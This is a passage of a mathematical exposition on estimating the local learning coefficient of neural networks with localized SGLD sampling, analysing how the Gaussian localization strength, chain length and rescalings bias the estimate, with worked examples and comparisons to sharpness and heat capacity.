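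Papers use different conventions for the Gaussian term, so a value of γ means little without knowing which one applies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the method to an agent's regret instead of a log-likelihood, uses a variance σ², so γ = 1/σ². Furman and Lau print the density with γ|w − w*|², omitting the factor ½, although their sampling rule corresponds to the version that includes it. Lau and colleagues also use γ for the radius of the ball, so a larger value widens the region there but narrows it in the Gaussian.

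### The procedure

1. Compute the reference loss L_n(w*) on the full dataset of n samples.
2. Set β = 1/log n, using the natural logarithm, and choose γ.
3. Start a sampler at w* and run it on the localized tempered posterior.
4. Discard the early draws, during which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*.
5. Average the training loss over the remaining draws w_1, …, w_T.
6. Subtract L_n(w*) from this average and multiply by nβ.

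The usual sampler is SGLD. At each step it draws a minibatch, computes the gradient of the minibatch loss L_b, and moves the parameters by

Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in each coordinate. The first term in the bracket lowers the loss, the second pulls the parameters back towards w*, and the noise keeps them from settling. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The minibatch loss, already computed for the gradient, can also serve as an unbiased estimate of L_n(w) in the average. The price is that SGLD has no general guarantee of sampling from the right distribution, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out. Furman and Lau compared it with a sampler that uses full-dataset gradients and corrects its own numerical errors, on a small network with two hidden layers. The two agreed closely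 for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. The formula does not depend on this choice: *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same average with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a full-gradient method.

Suppose that n = 50,000. Then log n is 10.82 and nβ is about 4,621. If the loss is 0.1000 at w* and averages 0.1050 over the draws, then

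λ̂ = 4,621 × 0.0050 ≈ 23.1.

The multiplier makes λ̂ sensitive to small errors in either loss. An error of 0.0002, too small to notice on a training curve, changes λ̂ by about 0.9.

### A slope on a volume curve

The estimator also has an exact geometric meaning, which does not rely on large n. Write t = nβ, keep the data, w* and γ fixed, and define

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²) dw.

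The integrand is the localized tempered posterior before normalization, up to a constant factor, so the derivative of log Z is an average, as it was for F_n(β):

d log Z / dt = −E[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)].

Multiplying both sides by −t gives

λ̂ = −d log Z / d log t.

On a plot of log Z against log t, λ̂ is the negative of the slope at the chosen t. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) gives the same derivative in the notation of statistical physics.

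Z(t) is a smoothed measure of volume. Assume that no parameter in the sampled region has a lower training loss than w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of parameters with training loss at most L_n(w*) + ε, weighted by the Gaussian factor. Then, by the same step as for the free energy,

Z(t) = t ∫ exp(−tε) V(ε) dε.

Differentiating shows that λ̂ is a weighted average of the volume curve's local exponent, d log V / d log ε, with weights proportional to V(ε) exp(−tε). If V(ε) is exactly cε^λ, the local exponent is λ everywhere, so λ̂ = λ. If the exponent changes with ε, λ̂ depends mainly on the exponent at values of ε where the weights are large.

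For a power law, the weights peak at ε = λ/t, which is also the average rise in loss. In the numerical example this is 0.005, and the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.001. The estimate of 23.1 therefore describes how fast the volume grows at losses roughly 0.004 to 0.006 above the reference. It contains almost no information about the volume at 0.0001 above the reference, whereas the theoretical λ(w*) is defined for the population loss in the limit as ε goes to zero.

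For the loss u²v², the slope approaches its limit of ½ as slowly under a Gaussian factor as it does on the square. Cai calculates that with t = 10,000, γ = 0.25 and the Gaussian centred at (0.2, 0.2), exact averaging gives 0.430. With the Gaussian centred on the origin, Cai's approximation is

½ − 1/(log(16t/γ²) − 0.577),

and halving the shortfall would require raising t from 10⁴ to about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. No improvement in the sampler would help, since 0.430 is the correct average at that t.

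The identity holds for any positive t, including values that the WBIC argument does not cover. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 in one set of runs that vary the weights of a single attention head, a single layer or the full model. No sample size gives this value with β = 1/log n, because n/log n is at least about 2.72 for n above one. The estimate is still a slope, but at a much coarser loss scale. An estimate of 5 would correspond to an average rise in loss of 2.8.

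The slope can also have the opposite sign. If the loss decreases in some direction from w*, Z(t) may grow with t, which makes λ̂ negative. For a loss with constant gradient g, Cai's formula gives λ̂ = −t²|g|²/γ.

### Compared with PAC-Bayes flatness

Averaging the loss over perturbed weights is an older idea. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from some distribution, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used it to define expected sharpness:

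E[L_n(w* + ν)] − L_n(w*), with ν Gaussian of standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Lau and colleagues note that, apart from the factor nβ, their estimator has the same form as expected sharpness. Expected sharpness uses a Gaussian distribution chosen in advance, while λ̂ uses a posterior whose shape depends on the loss.

If a quadratic loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, Gaussian noise with fixed variance σ² raises the average loss by ½σ²(1 + 100). The steep direction accounts for 99 per cent of this increase, and rescaling the parameters would change the result. When γ is small compared with t times either curvature, the localized posterior is ten times narrower in the steep direction, so each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2t) and adds ½ to λ̂. In a direction where the loss grows like w⁴, the posterior is even wider and not Gaussian, and that direction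 adds ¼ to λ̂. The usual approximation to expected sharpness, ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, gives zero for that direction.

The LLC estimator fixes the temperature and measures the resulting rise in loss. Other flatness measures set a limit on how far performance may drop and look for a perturbation that meets it. For example, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) takes the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 0.1 and compares its size with the norm of the weights.

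A PAC-Bayes bound contains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the weights and a prior chosen without the data. Neyshabur and colleagues stress that sharpness cannot control generalization without it, and found cases in which networks trained on random labels were less sharp, by a worst-case measure, than networks trained on true ones. The LLC estimator omits the corresponding term. From the definition of Z,

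−log [Z(t)/Z(0)] = λ̂ + KL,

where KL is the divergence of the localized posterior from the Gaussian factor alone. The left side is the full cost of concentrating near w* at this temperature, and λ̂ is only the part due to the loss. A low λ̂ is therefore not a PAC-Bayes guarantee.

### Compared with heat capacity

In physics, Z(t) is a partition function. If the loss is an energy and T = 1/t is the temperature, then λ̂ is the average energy minus the energy at w*, all divided by T. A classical particle in a quadratic well has an average potential energy of T/2 per direction, which matches the contribution of ½ per parameter in a regular model. In a quartic well the average is T/4.

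LaMont and Wiggins (2017) worked out this correspondence for Bayesian statistics in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, with sample size as inverse temperature and the prior as the density of states. For a regular model with K parameters, they obtain a heat capacity of K/2 at large sample sizes, the same as for a free particle in K dimensions. For a singular model, they obtain λ, which they write as γ/2. Their γ is unrelated to localization.

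Lau and colleagues accordingly describe LLC estimation as measuring a heat capacity by simulation. This is accurate only in the low-temperature limit. Heat capacity is the rate at which average energy changes with temperature, which equals t²Var[L_n(w)], the quantity in Imai's variance-based estimator. Differentiating λ̂ gives the relation between the two:

t²Var[L_n(w)] = λ̂ − dλ̂/d log t.

The heat capacity and λ̂ agree wherever λ̂ has stopped changing with t. In Cai's example with the loss u²v², λ̂ is still rising slowly, so the heat capacity is 0.425 where λ̂ is 0.430. The variance can be computed without a reference loss, but noise from minibatch evaluation inflates it.

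*Learning Capacity* (2023) defines a related quantity by varying the amount of data instead of the temperature. The quantity is N² times the rate at which the test loss falls as the number of samples N grows. It also equals half the number of parameters when the Hessian is positive definite and the prior is uniform. Lau and colleagues regard it as a finite-sample version of the learning coefficient. It requires comparing datasets of different sizes, whereas λ̂ requires one dataset and one trained network.

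## Choosing the localization strength

The Gaussian term keeps the sampler near w*, but it also holds the draws closer to the minimum than the loss alone would, which lowers the estimate. This effect can be large at the values of nβ used in practice, even if it is harmless in the limit of large n, as Lau and colleagues conjecture. For simple losses we can calculate the effect exactly.

### A soft count of directions

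Suppose that the training loss is quadratic with its minimum at w*, and that its Hessian has eigenvalues h_1, …, h_d. Let x_i be the displacement from w* along the i-th eigenvector. The localized tempered posterior is then proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) x_i²),

so each x_i is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The average excess loss is ½ Σ h_i/(nβh_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

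Without the Gaussian, every direction with positive curvature would add ½ to the estimate, for a total of d/2. With it, a direction adds nearly ½ if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), exactly ¼ if its curvature equals that threshold, and very little if it is far below. For n = 10⁵, nβ ≈ 8,686, and the threshold at γ = 1 is about 0.0001. Curvatures of 1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ then contribute 0.500, 0.232 and 0.004.

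This sum also appears in ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing half the squared error plus a penalty (α/2)|w|². Its effective number of parameters is Σ e_i/(e_i + α), where the e_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix XᵀX formed from the inputs. With unit noise, e_i = nh_i, so λ̂ is half the effective number of parameters when α = γ/β = γ log n. At n = 10⁵ and γ = 1, α is 11.5. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* derives the same sum and identifies it as half of David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters, from his 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks.

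Each flat direction contributes little to the estimate, but a network can have very many. If 1,000 of a million parameters have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 10⁻⁶, then at nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1 the steep directions add 500 to the estimate and the flat ones add 4,300. Raising γ to 10 leaves the steep contribution almost unchanged and cuts the flat one to about 430, so the total falls from 4,800 to 930. The exact LLC of this loss is 500,000, because every curvature is positive.

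If all curvatures lie far below the threshold, the sum reduces to

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ) Σ h_i,

which is nβ times the PAC-Bayes expected sharpness for Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ. The estimator has then lost the property that set it apart from sharpness, because the loss no longer shapes the distribution over which it averages.

A published setting for a large language model comes close to this regime. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. With these values, the threshold curvature is 30, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.016, and one of curvature 150 contributes 0.42. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of Hessian eigenvalues in large transformers, but they cite 150 as the largest eigenvalue that other researchers estimated in a small trained image network.

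Chen and Murfet have a theoretical reason to want a high threshold. Their main theorem gives conditions under which LLC estimates cannot distinguish the true distribution of text from a simplified one that lacks its weaker statistical patterns. The proof follows two sampling chains, one for each distribution, and relies on the pull towards w* to stop them drifting apart. This requires every curvature in the sampled region to stay below γ/(nβ), which is 30 here. In the quadratic case, every direction then contributes less than ¼ to the estimate. Chen and Murfet suggest that one could halve nβ and double γ, which would raise the bound to 120. A direction of curvature 1 would then contribute only 0.004.

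### Degenerate directions

The Gaussian suppresses degenerate directions more strongly than quadratic ones. For example, the one-parameter loss w^(2k), for which λ = 1/(2k), confines w on its own to a width of about (nβ)^(−1/(2k)). At that width, the Gaussian term is about ½γ(nβ)^(−1/k). The Gaussian has little effect only if this term is small, so γ must be far below (nβ)^(1/k). At nβ = 8,686, that bound is 8,686 for a quadratic loss, 93 for w⁴ and 21 for w⁶.

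Integration by parts gives the exact shortfall:

λ̂ = (1 − γE[w²]) / (2k).

The product γE[w²] is the ratio of E[w²] to 1/γ, its value under the Gaussian alone. The ratio is close to 0 when the loss confines w much more tightly than the Gaussian does, which makes λ̂ close to 1/(2k), and close to 1 when the Gaussian confines w much more tightly than the loss does, which makes λ̂ close to 0.

With nβ = 10, the limit on γ for w⁴ is about 3, so at γ = 300 the Gaussian dominates. The average of w⁴ is then 3/γ², which gives λ̂ = 30/90,000 ≈ 0.0003 instead of 0.25. A quadratic direction, w², still gives 0.031. It therefore contributes about a hundred times as much to the estimate as the quartic direction, although its true coefficient is only twice as large.

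### Crossing valleys

For the loss w1²w2², removing the Gaussian is not an option. The loss vanishes along both axes, which extend to infinity, so an unconfined posterior has infinite total mass. To see this, write t = nβ and integrate over w2 first:

Z(t) = ∫ √(π/(tw1² + γ/2)) exp(−γw1²/2) dw1.

When γ = 0, the integrand is proportional to 1/|w1|, so its integral diverges at both zero and infinity. Any positive γ makes the integral finite.

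The substitution w1 = √(γ/2t) sinh s turns the remaining integral into a standard one. With z = γ²/(8t),

Z(t) = √(π/t) e^z K0(z),

where K0 is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. The estimate is the negative slope of log Z against log t. Since z is proportional to 1/t and the derivative of K0 is −K1, the next function in the same family, we get

λ̂ = ½ + z(1 − K1(z)/K0(z)).

Cai obtains the same result for a Gaussian centred on the crossing point. At nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, z is 0.0000144 and λ̂ is 0.41. The estimate approaches ½ slowly as γ decreases or nβ increases. Because the formula depends only on γ²/(nβ), reducing γ by a factor of 10 has the same effect as increasing nβ by a factor of 100.

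| Loss | λ | λ̂ at nβ = 8,686, γ = 1 | λ̂ at nβ = 8,686, γ = 100 | λ̂ at nβ = 10, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.031 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 0.249 | 0.176 | 0.0003 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 0.164 | 0.038 | 0.000006 |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 0.411 | 0.174 | 0.0001 |

At γ = 100, the quadratic direction's contribution to the LLC estimate is almost unchanged, but the w⁶ direction's contribution has fallen by more than three quarters. A γ that looks safe by the soft count can therefore still hide the degeneracy that the LLC is meant to measure.

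### Too weak and too strong

These examples might suggest making γ as small as the integral allows. But a weak Gaussian lets the sampler reach other parts of the landscape, which may be more degenerate than w* or have lower loss. The loss w1²w2⁴ shows both errors at w* = (0, 0.5), where the local coefficient is ½ but the line w2 = 0, half a unit away, has coefficient ¼. Integrating over w1 exactly and over w2 numerically, at nβ = 8,686, gives:

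| γ | Width of the Gaussian, 1/√γ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At γ = 1 and γ = 10, most of the posterior mass lies near the line w2 = 0, so the estimate is close to that line's coefficient. At γ = 1,000, the draws stay near w*, but the Gaussian confines w1 nearly as much as the loss does. The estimates at 10 and 1,000 agree to two decimals, but localization is too weak in the first case and too strong in the second. The ranges of γ that produce these two errors overlap, so the estimate peaks at about 0.42 and no γ recovers ½ at this nβ.

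Lau and colleagues describe similar failures in practice. If the sampler moves into a region with lower loss than w*, the estimate can become negative even when w* is a local minimum. A larger γ, smaller steps, or shorter chains help prevent this, though the last two risk too little exploration. But if γ is too large, the pull towards w* overwhelms the gradient of the loss and the estimate loses sensitivity to the local geometry. For runs that fall to lower loss or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size gradually, and lengthening the chain until the loss levels off again.

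They base this advice largely on their tests with deep linear networks. They used γ = 1 for those networks and for ResNet18, an image classifier, but γ = 100 for a network trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and for a small language model. The range from 1 to 10 does not give the same localization strength in every problem, because the effect of γ depends on nβ and on the scale of the weights. In the million-parameter example above, the estimates at γ = 1 and γ = 10 differed by a factor of five.

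In a large network the two requirements can conflict. At γ = 1 the Gaussian lets a weight that does not affect the loss move by about 1, which is far larger than a typical weight in many networks. If a typical weight is 0.03, limiting movement to that size requires γ ≈ 1,100. But with 50,000 samples, nβ is about 4,621, so a quartic direction w⁴ would need γ well below 68.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found this conflict in Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of Pythia-6.9B. With standard localization, the draws moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the Gaussian was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the draws. The study therefore changes one attention head or layer component at a time and restricts the draws to an explicit region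 where the predictions are preserved. It also evaluates a quadratic approximation of the loss on the same draws, to separate the soft count from any part of the estimate that curvature does not explain.

### Chain length as a second localizer

All the formulas so far assume that the sampler has reached equilibrium. In a flat direction, the pull towards w* may need far more steps than the chain contains. In Lau and colleagues' version of SGLD with step size ε, each step shrinks a displacement by the fraction ε(nβh + γ)/2 and adds noise of variance ε. A chain that starts at w* therefore reaches, after T small steps, a variance of about

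(1 − exp(−ε(nβh + γ)T)) / (nβh + γ).

If εγT is small, γ has almost no effect, and a direction with curvature h contributes ½(1 − exp(−εnβhT)) to the estimate. The chain length T then sets a separate threshold, at a curvature of about 1/(εnβT). Along directions much flatter than this, the chain has not run long enough to raise the loss much.

The table compares the two thresholds for published settings. One comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which studies small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. It uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, with chains of 4,000 steps. We assume the same update rule throughout the table and ignore the extra noise from minibatch gradients.

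| Setting | nβ | γ | Threshold from the Gaussian, γ/(nβ) | Threshold from the chain, 1/(εnβT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks of about 1M parameters | 72,382 | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.0055 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,621 | 1 | 0.00022 | 0.36 |
| Lau and colleagues, MNIST network | 5,453 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00033 | 0.17 |
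| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 300 | 30 | 10 |

In the first four rows the chain's threshold is higher, often by a factor of several hundred. Changing γ from 1 to 10 in the ResNet18 runs would have had almost no direct effect, because at γ = 1 the pull takes about 10 million steps to have an effect and the chains ran for 3,000. In the last row γ matters more, although the chain's threshold would rise to 100 at ε = 10⁻⁵, the smaller step size that Chen and Murfet also list.

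Cai's sweep over the width of the Gaussian shows the same effect for the loss w1²w2² at nβ = 10,000. As the width increases from 1 to 50 and γ falls from 1 to 0.0004, the mean estimate changes only from 0.387 to 0.394, and the means at widths of 20 and 50 agree to four decimals. Exact averaging would give about 0.46 at a width of 50. With Cai's step size, however, a chain of 100,000 steps spreads only about one unit along a flat valley, so widening the Gaussian hardly changes where the chain goes. Cai warns against taking this stable range as proof that the estimate does not depend on the width.

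An estimate that stays constant as γ varies may mean either that the Gaussian is harmless or that the chain is too short for the Gaussian to affect it. Repeating the sweep with chains several times longer can distinguish these cases. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate.

### Loss of invariance

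The theoretical LLC is invariant under smooth changes of coordinates because it is defined in the limit of small ε. But the estimator uses a finite nβ, and its Gaussian term depends on Euclidean distance, which such changes do not generally preserve.

When γ is fixed, rescaling a single parameter can change λ̂. The loss w²/2 has curvature 1, which gives λ̂ = 0.500 at nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1. Written in terms of v = 100w, the same loss has curvature 10⁻⁴, which gives λ̂ = 0.232 with the same nβ and γ. Dividing γ by 100² would restore the original value, but a fixed rule such as "use γ = 1" leaves γ unchanged.

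Neural networks have such rescalings built in. For example, suppose the linear network y = w1w2x has unit noise and inputs of unit variance, and the true function is y = x. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both represent the true function and have an LLC of ½. Each has one flat direction and one curved direction, with curvature w1² + w2², which is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the soft count is 0.03 at the first point and 0.38 at the second. At nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, both estimates are close to ½ because both curvatures are far above the threshold.

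In a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it does not change the network's function. Lau and colleagues rescaled small ReLU networks this way, varying the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to statistical error. Furman and Lau also report invariance "with proper preconditioning", which means multiplying the sampler's steps by a matrix that adjusts their size for each parameter.

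The preconditioning accounts for much of this result. Lau and colleagues set the matrix by hand from the known rescaling constant. If the matrix scales both the step and the noise to match the rescaling, as in Furman and Lau's update rule, the sampler follows the same path as in the original coordinates, apart from the effect of the pull towards w*. The estimate is then invariant by construction whenever that pull is negligible. The same preconditioner would not help with a large γ and a chain long enough to equilibrate, because it changes how fast the sampler moves but not the distribution it samples from. Lau and colleagues note that they tested only one easy case and that practical use would require learning the matrix from the samples.

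### Comparing estimates

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained model, changing only the sampler's settings. At each of several step sizes, the estimate varied log-linearly with γ. The paper attributes this to the growth in parameter volume as the sampler becomes less localized. It concludes that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that estimates are comparable only when the settings are the same.

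The soft count offers a more specific explanation for a straight line against log γ, which is that the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If there are ρ of them per unit of log h, raising log γ by one moves the threshold past about ρ eigenvalues and lowers λ̂ by ρ/2. The line would then describe how the curvatures are distributed and would not identify a single coefficient. A plateau over a wide range of γ would be better evidence of a single coefficient, provided the chain is long enough for γ to have an effect.

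In Cai's experiments on MNIST networks, the variance-based estimate (the heat capacity) also depended strongly on the width of the Gaussian. After 40 passes over the data, widening the Gaussian eightfold raised the estimate from 64.5 to 840. The direction in which the estimate changed during training depended less on the width. It fell between the first pass and the fortieth in all 20 combinations of network and width, and rose again by the hundredth in 19 of them. Cai recommends stating the width and checking whether a pattern persists over several widths.

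Using the same γ can make comparisons unfair when networks have weights of different sizes. With γ = 1 throughout, Lau and colleagues found lower estimates for ResNet18 networks trained with a stronger penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which changes the curvature and therefore which directions exceed the threshold, so scale alone could explain some of the difference. Two later methods scale the Gaussian to the weights. Cai sets its width relative to the norm of the network's parameters, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* measures each displacement in units of the root-mean-square weight in the same tensor. Under the second convention, multiplying a whole tensor by a constant rescales the Gaussian with it, so the layer rescalings that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged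 no longer affect the estimate.

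## What the estimate converges to

Watanabe's theorem implies that λ̂ approaches λ(w*) as n grows if the parameters stay in a small closed region around w*. Practitioners use a Gaussian term instead. For that term, it is a conjecture that the distortions γ causes at finite n fade with more data, so that λ̂ approaches λ(w*) for any reasonable γ. Simple examples show that γ must usually grow with n for this to happen.

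### The proved case

Watanabe's Theorem 4, the expansion behind WBIC, assumes a compact parameter set W with a minimizer of the population loss in its interior. The prior must not change with n, and the model must have relatively finite variance.

The proof uses compactness early on to bound the sampling noise. Let K(w) be the excess population loss, and fix r below ½. By Watanabe's first lemma, parameters with K(w) above n^(−r) together contribute less than about exp(−√n) to the integrals that define the average. On a compact set, sampling noise changes nK(w) by at most √n times a random factor that stays bounded in probability. For these parameters, nK(w) is at least n^(1−r), which outgrows √n even after multiplication by β = β0/log n. The remaining parameters have almost minimal loss, and resolution of singularities describes the loss there.

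The theorem also holds in a neighbourhood of w*. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), which studies how well samplers explore such neighbourhoods, states it for a connected open set with compact closure. If w* meets the conditions for the local free-energy expansion in that neighbourhood, and the tempered posterior is confined to its closure, λ̂ is an asymptotically unbiased estimator of λ(w*). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a similar result for an agent's regret, with an estimator restricted to a fixed region.

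A Gaussian with fixed γ, cut off at the edge of the neighbourhood, is a smooth positive prior on a compact set, so the theorem applies and γ does not affect the limit.

### The conjecture

Lau and colleagues use the full Gaussian, without a cutoff. In their version of Theorem 4, the local WBIC is nL_n(w*) + λ̃(w*) log n to leading order, where λ̃(w*) is the coefficient for the Gaussian-weighted problem and could differ from λ(w*). They conjecture that the two coefficients are equal "given certain conditions on γ". They leave the proof and the conditions to future work, and say that all their experiments so far agree with the conjecture.

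Later papers have not closed the gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same Gaussian and acknowledge that their theorem does not cover it because its support is not compact. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* remarks that the SGLD-based estimator is probably biased even asymptotically.

Cutting the Gaussian off at a very large radius would make its support compact, so Theorem 4 would apply, but this fixes only the smaller part of the problem. The theorem would describe the lowest-loss parameters anywhere in that large set, and its coefficient would be the smallest one among them. The choice of w* and γ affects only the prior density at those parameters, which enters the bounded terms. So if γ is fixed and w* is a global minimizer, λ̃(w*) is the global learning coefficient. If some other parameter has lower loss than w*, the expansion fails at its first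 term, because the leading term of the free energy is n times that lower loss instead of nL_n(w*).

### A lower basin elsewhere

Suppose that a second basin has loss lower than L_n(w*) by δ and lies at distance r from w*. If the two basins are narrow and have the same shape, the localized tempered posterior favours the second by a factor of

exp(nβδ − γr²/2).

With δ = 0.001, r = 1 and n = 10⁵, nβ is 8,686, and the lower loss alone multiplies the second basin's posterior mass, relative to that of the basin around w*, by e^8.7, or about 5,900. The Gaussian offsets this only if γ exceeds 17.4. At γ = 1, the second basin holds 99.97 per cent of the posterior mass. Draws from it have losses about 0.001 below those around w*, which lowers λ̂ by 8.7. If both basins have a coefficient of 5, the exact posterior average gives λ̂ = −3.7.

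Even at γ = 17.4, half the posterior mass is in the wrong basin, and λ̂ is 4.3 too low. The error doesn't fall below 0.1 until γ is about 26.

If γ is fixed, nβδ grows without limit as n grows, and λ̂ goes to minus infinity. To prevent this, γ must grow in proportion to nβ. But for the estimate to reflect a degenerate direction in which the loss grows like w^(2k), γ must stay far below (nβ)^(1/k).

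| n | nβ | γ needed to offset the lower basin | Upper limit for w⁴ | Upper limit for w⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 145 | 0.29 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 10⁵ | 8,686 | 17 | 93 | 21 |
| 10⁷ | 620,000 | 1,241 | 788 | 85 |

At n = 10³, a range of γ values meets both requirements. At n = 10⁵, some values still meet both for w⁴, but practically none do for w⁶, and at n = 10⁷ no γ meets both even for w⁴. More data therefore makes the problem worse. Quadratic directions are safer because their upper limit on γ also grows in proportion to nβ. With curvature h, a suitable γ exists at every n if δ is much smaller than hr²/2, the quadratic's loss at distance r.

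Watanabe's lemma shows that the contribution of basins with higher loss than w* vanishes as n grows, whatever the value of γ.

### Equal loss, greater degeneracy

A second minimum with exactly the same loss as w* can also attract the posterior. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) proves this for an economic agent when many parameters fit the agent's data equally well. With a fixed, smooth, positive prior on a compact set, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient. After t observations, the odds in favour of a parameter with coefficient λ1 over one with a larger coefficient λ2 are of order t^(λ2−λ1), up to logarithmic factors. The prior changes these odds only by the ratio of its densities at the two parameters.

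In Jin's main example a worker explains a poor career through her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The excess loss is

½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²],

for a constant d between 0 and 1. The worker can fit the data perfectly with zero ability and any circumstances, or with q = c = d, where her circumstances exactly cancel her ability. The coefficient is ½ on the line q = 0 and 1 at the isolated point, so the worker comes to believe that she has no ability. For the same reason, an LLC estimate made at (d, d) with fixed γ would tend to ½ instead of 1.

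The loss w1²w2⁴ allows an exact calculation. At w* = (0, 1) the LLC is ½, but the line w2 = 0, at distance 1, has the same loss and coefficient ¼. Integrating the localized tempered posterior over w1 leaves a density for w2 proportional to

(nβw2⁴ + γ/2)^(−1/2) exp(−γ(w2 − 1)²/2).

For γ well above 1 this has a bump around w2 = 1, with a mass of order (nβ)^(−1/2) at fixed γ. It also has a spike at w2 = 0, where the Gaussian contributes a factor e^(−γ/2) but the mass shrinks only like (nβ)^(−1/4). For large nβ the spike outweighs the bump by a factor of about

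1.76 (γnβ)^(1/4) e^(−γ/2).

If γ is fixed, this ratio grows without limit and λ̂ tends to ¼. For the ratio to go to zero, γ must grow slightly faster than ½ log(nβ). Numerical integration shows how slowly the drift can set in:

| n | λ̂ at γ = 1 | λ̂ at γ = 10 | λ̂ at γ = 2 log(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10⁷ | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10⁹ | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

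At γ = 10 the estimate is nearly right for realistic datasets but gets worse as n increases. At γ = 1 it has already reached the wrong limit by n = 10⁵ and stays there as n increases, which might look like convergence to λ(w*).

More generally, if an equally good minimum at distance r has a coefficient smaller by Δλ, then, ignoring constant factors, γ must exceed

2Δλ log(nβ) / r².

This requirement is mild in two dimensions, but in a large network Δλ may be in the hundreds. With Δλ = 100, r = 1 and nβ = 8,686, γ would have to exceed 1,800, roughly twenty times the upper limit for a quartic direction.

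### Conditions that could make the conjecture true

These examples narrow down what a proof would have to assume about γ. If w* is a global minimizer, a γ that grows like a large multiple of log(nβ) is enough in these examples. The upper limits on γ are positive powers of nβ, which eventually outgrow any multiple of log(nβ), so such a γ eventually stays below them however degenerate the loss is. A rule such as γ = (log nβ)² would meet both requirements in the limit, but may meet neither at practical sample sizes. The prior would then change with n, which Watanabe's conditions exclude, so a proof would need new estimates.

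If w* is only a local minimum, γ has to grow in proportion to nβ, which is too fast when there are degenerate directions. The conjecture then needs a restriction on the parameter set as well as a condition on γ. This case matters for neural networks because the definition of the LLC is meant to cover local minima, and training is not guaranteed to find a global one.

### A hard ball

Restricting the posterior to a closed ball removes the influence of minima outside it, including those with lower loss and those that have equal loss but are more degenerate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball cannot raise the coefficient, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest one among its minimizers. So if w* still has the lowest loss in the ball, too large a ball can make the limit too low but not too high.

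At finite n, however, a ball in many dimensions acts much like a strong Gaussian. If the loss is flat in most of d directions, the restriction to radius R gives each single coordinate x a density proportional to about

(1 − x²/R²)^(d/2) ≈ exp(−dx²/(2R²)),

which is the effect of a Gaussian term with γ = d/R². With a million flat directions and a radius of 1, γ is effectively a million, and a typical coordinate moves by only 0.001. At nβ = 8,686 a quartic loss needs room to move by about 0.1 before it restrains the parameter. The ball would hide such a direction almost completely, although the theorem guarantees the right answer for large enough n.

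The Pythia-1B study, which also restricts its draws to an explicit region, avoids some of this crowding by varying one component at a time.

### What a finite chain computes

These limits are for averages over the exact posterior. A chain that starts at w* may not run long enough to reach the regions where that posterior has most of its mass.

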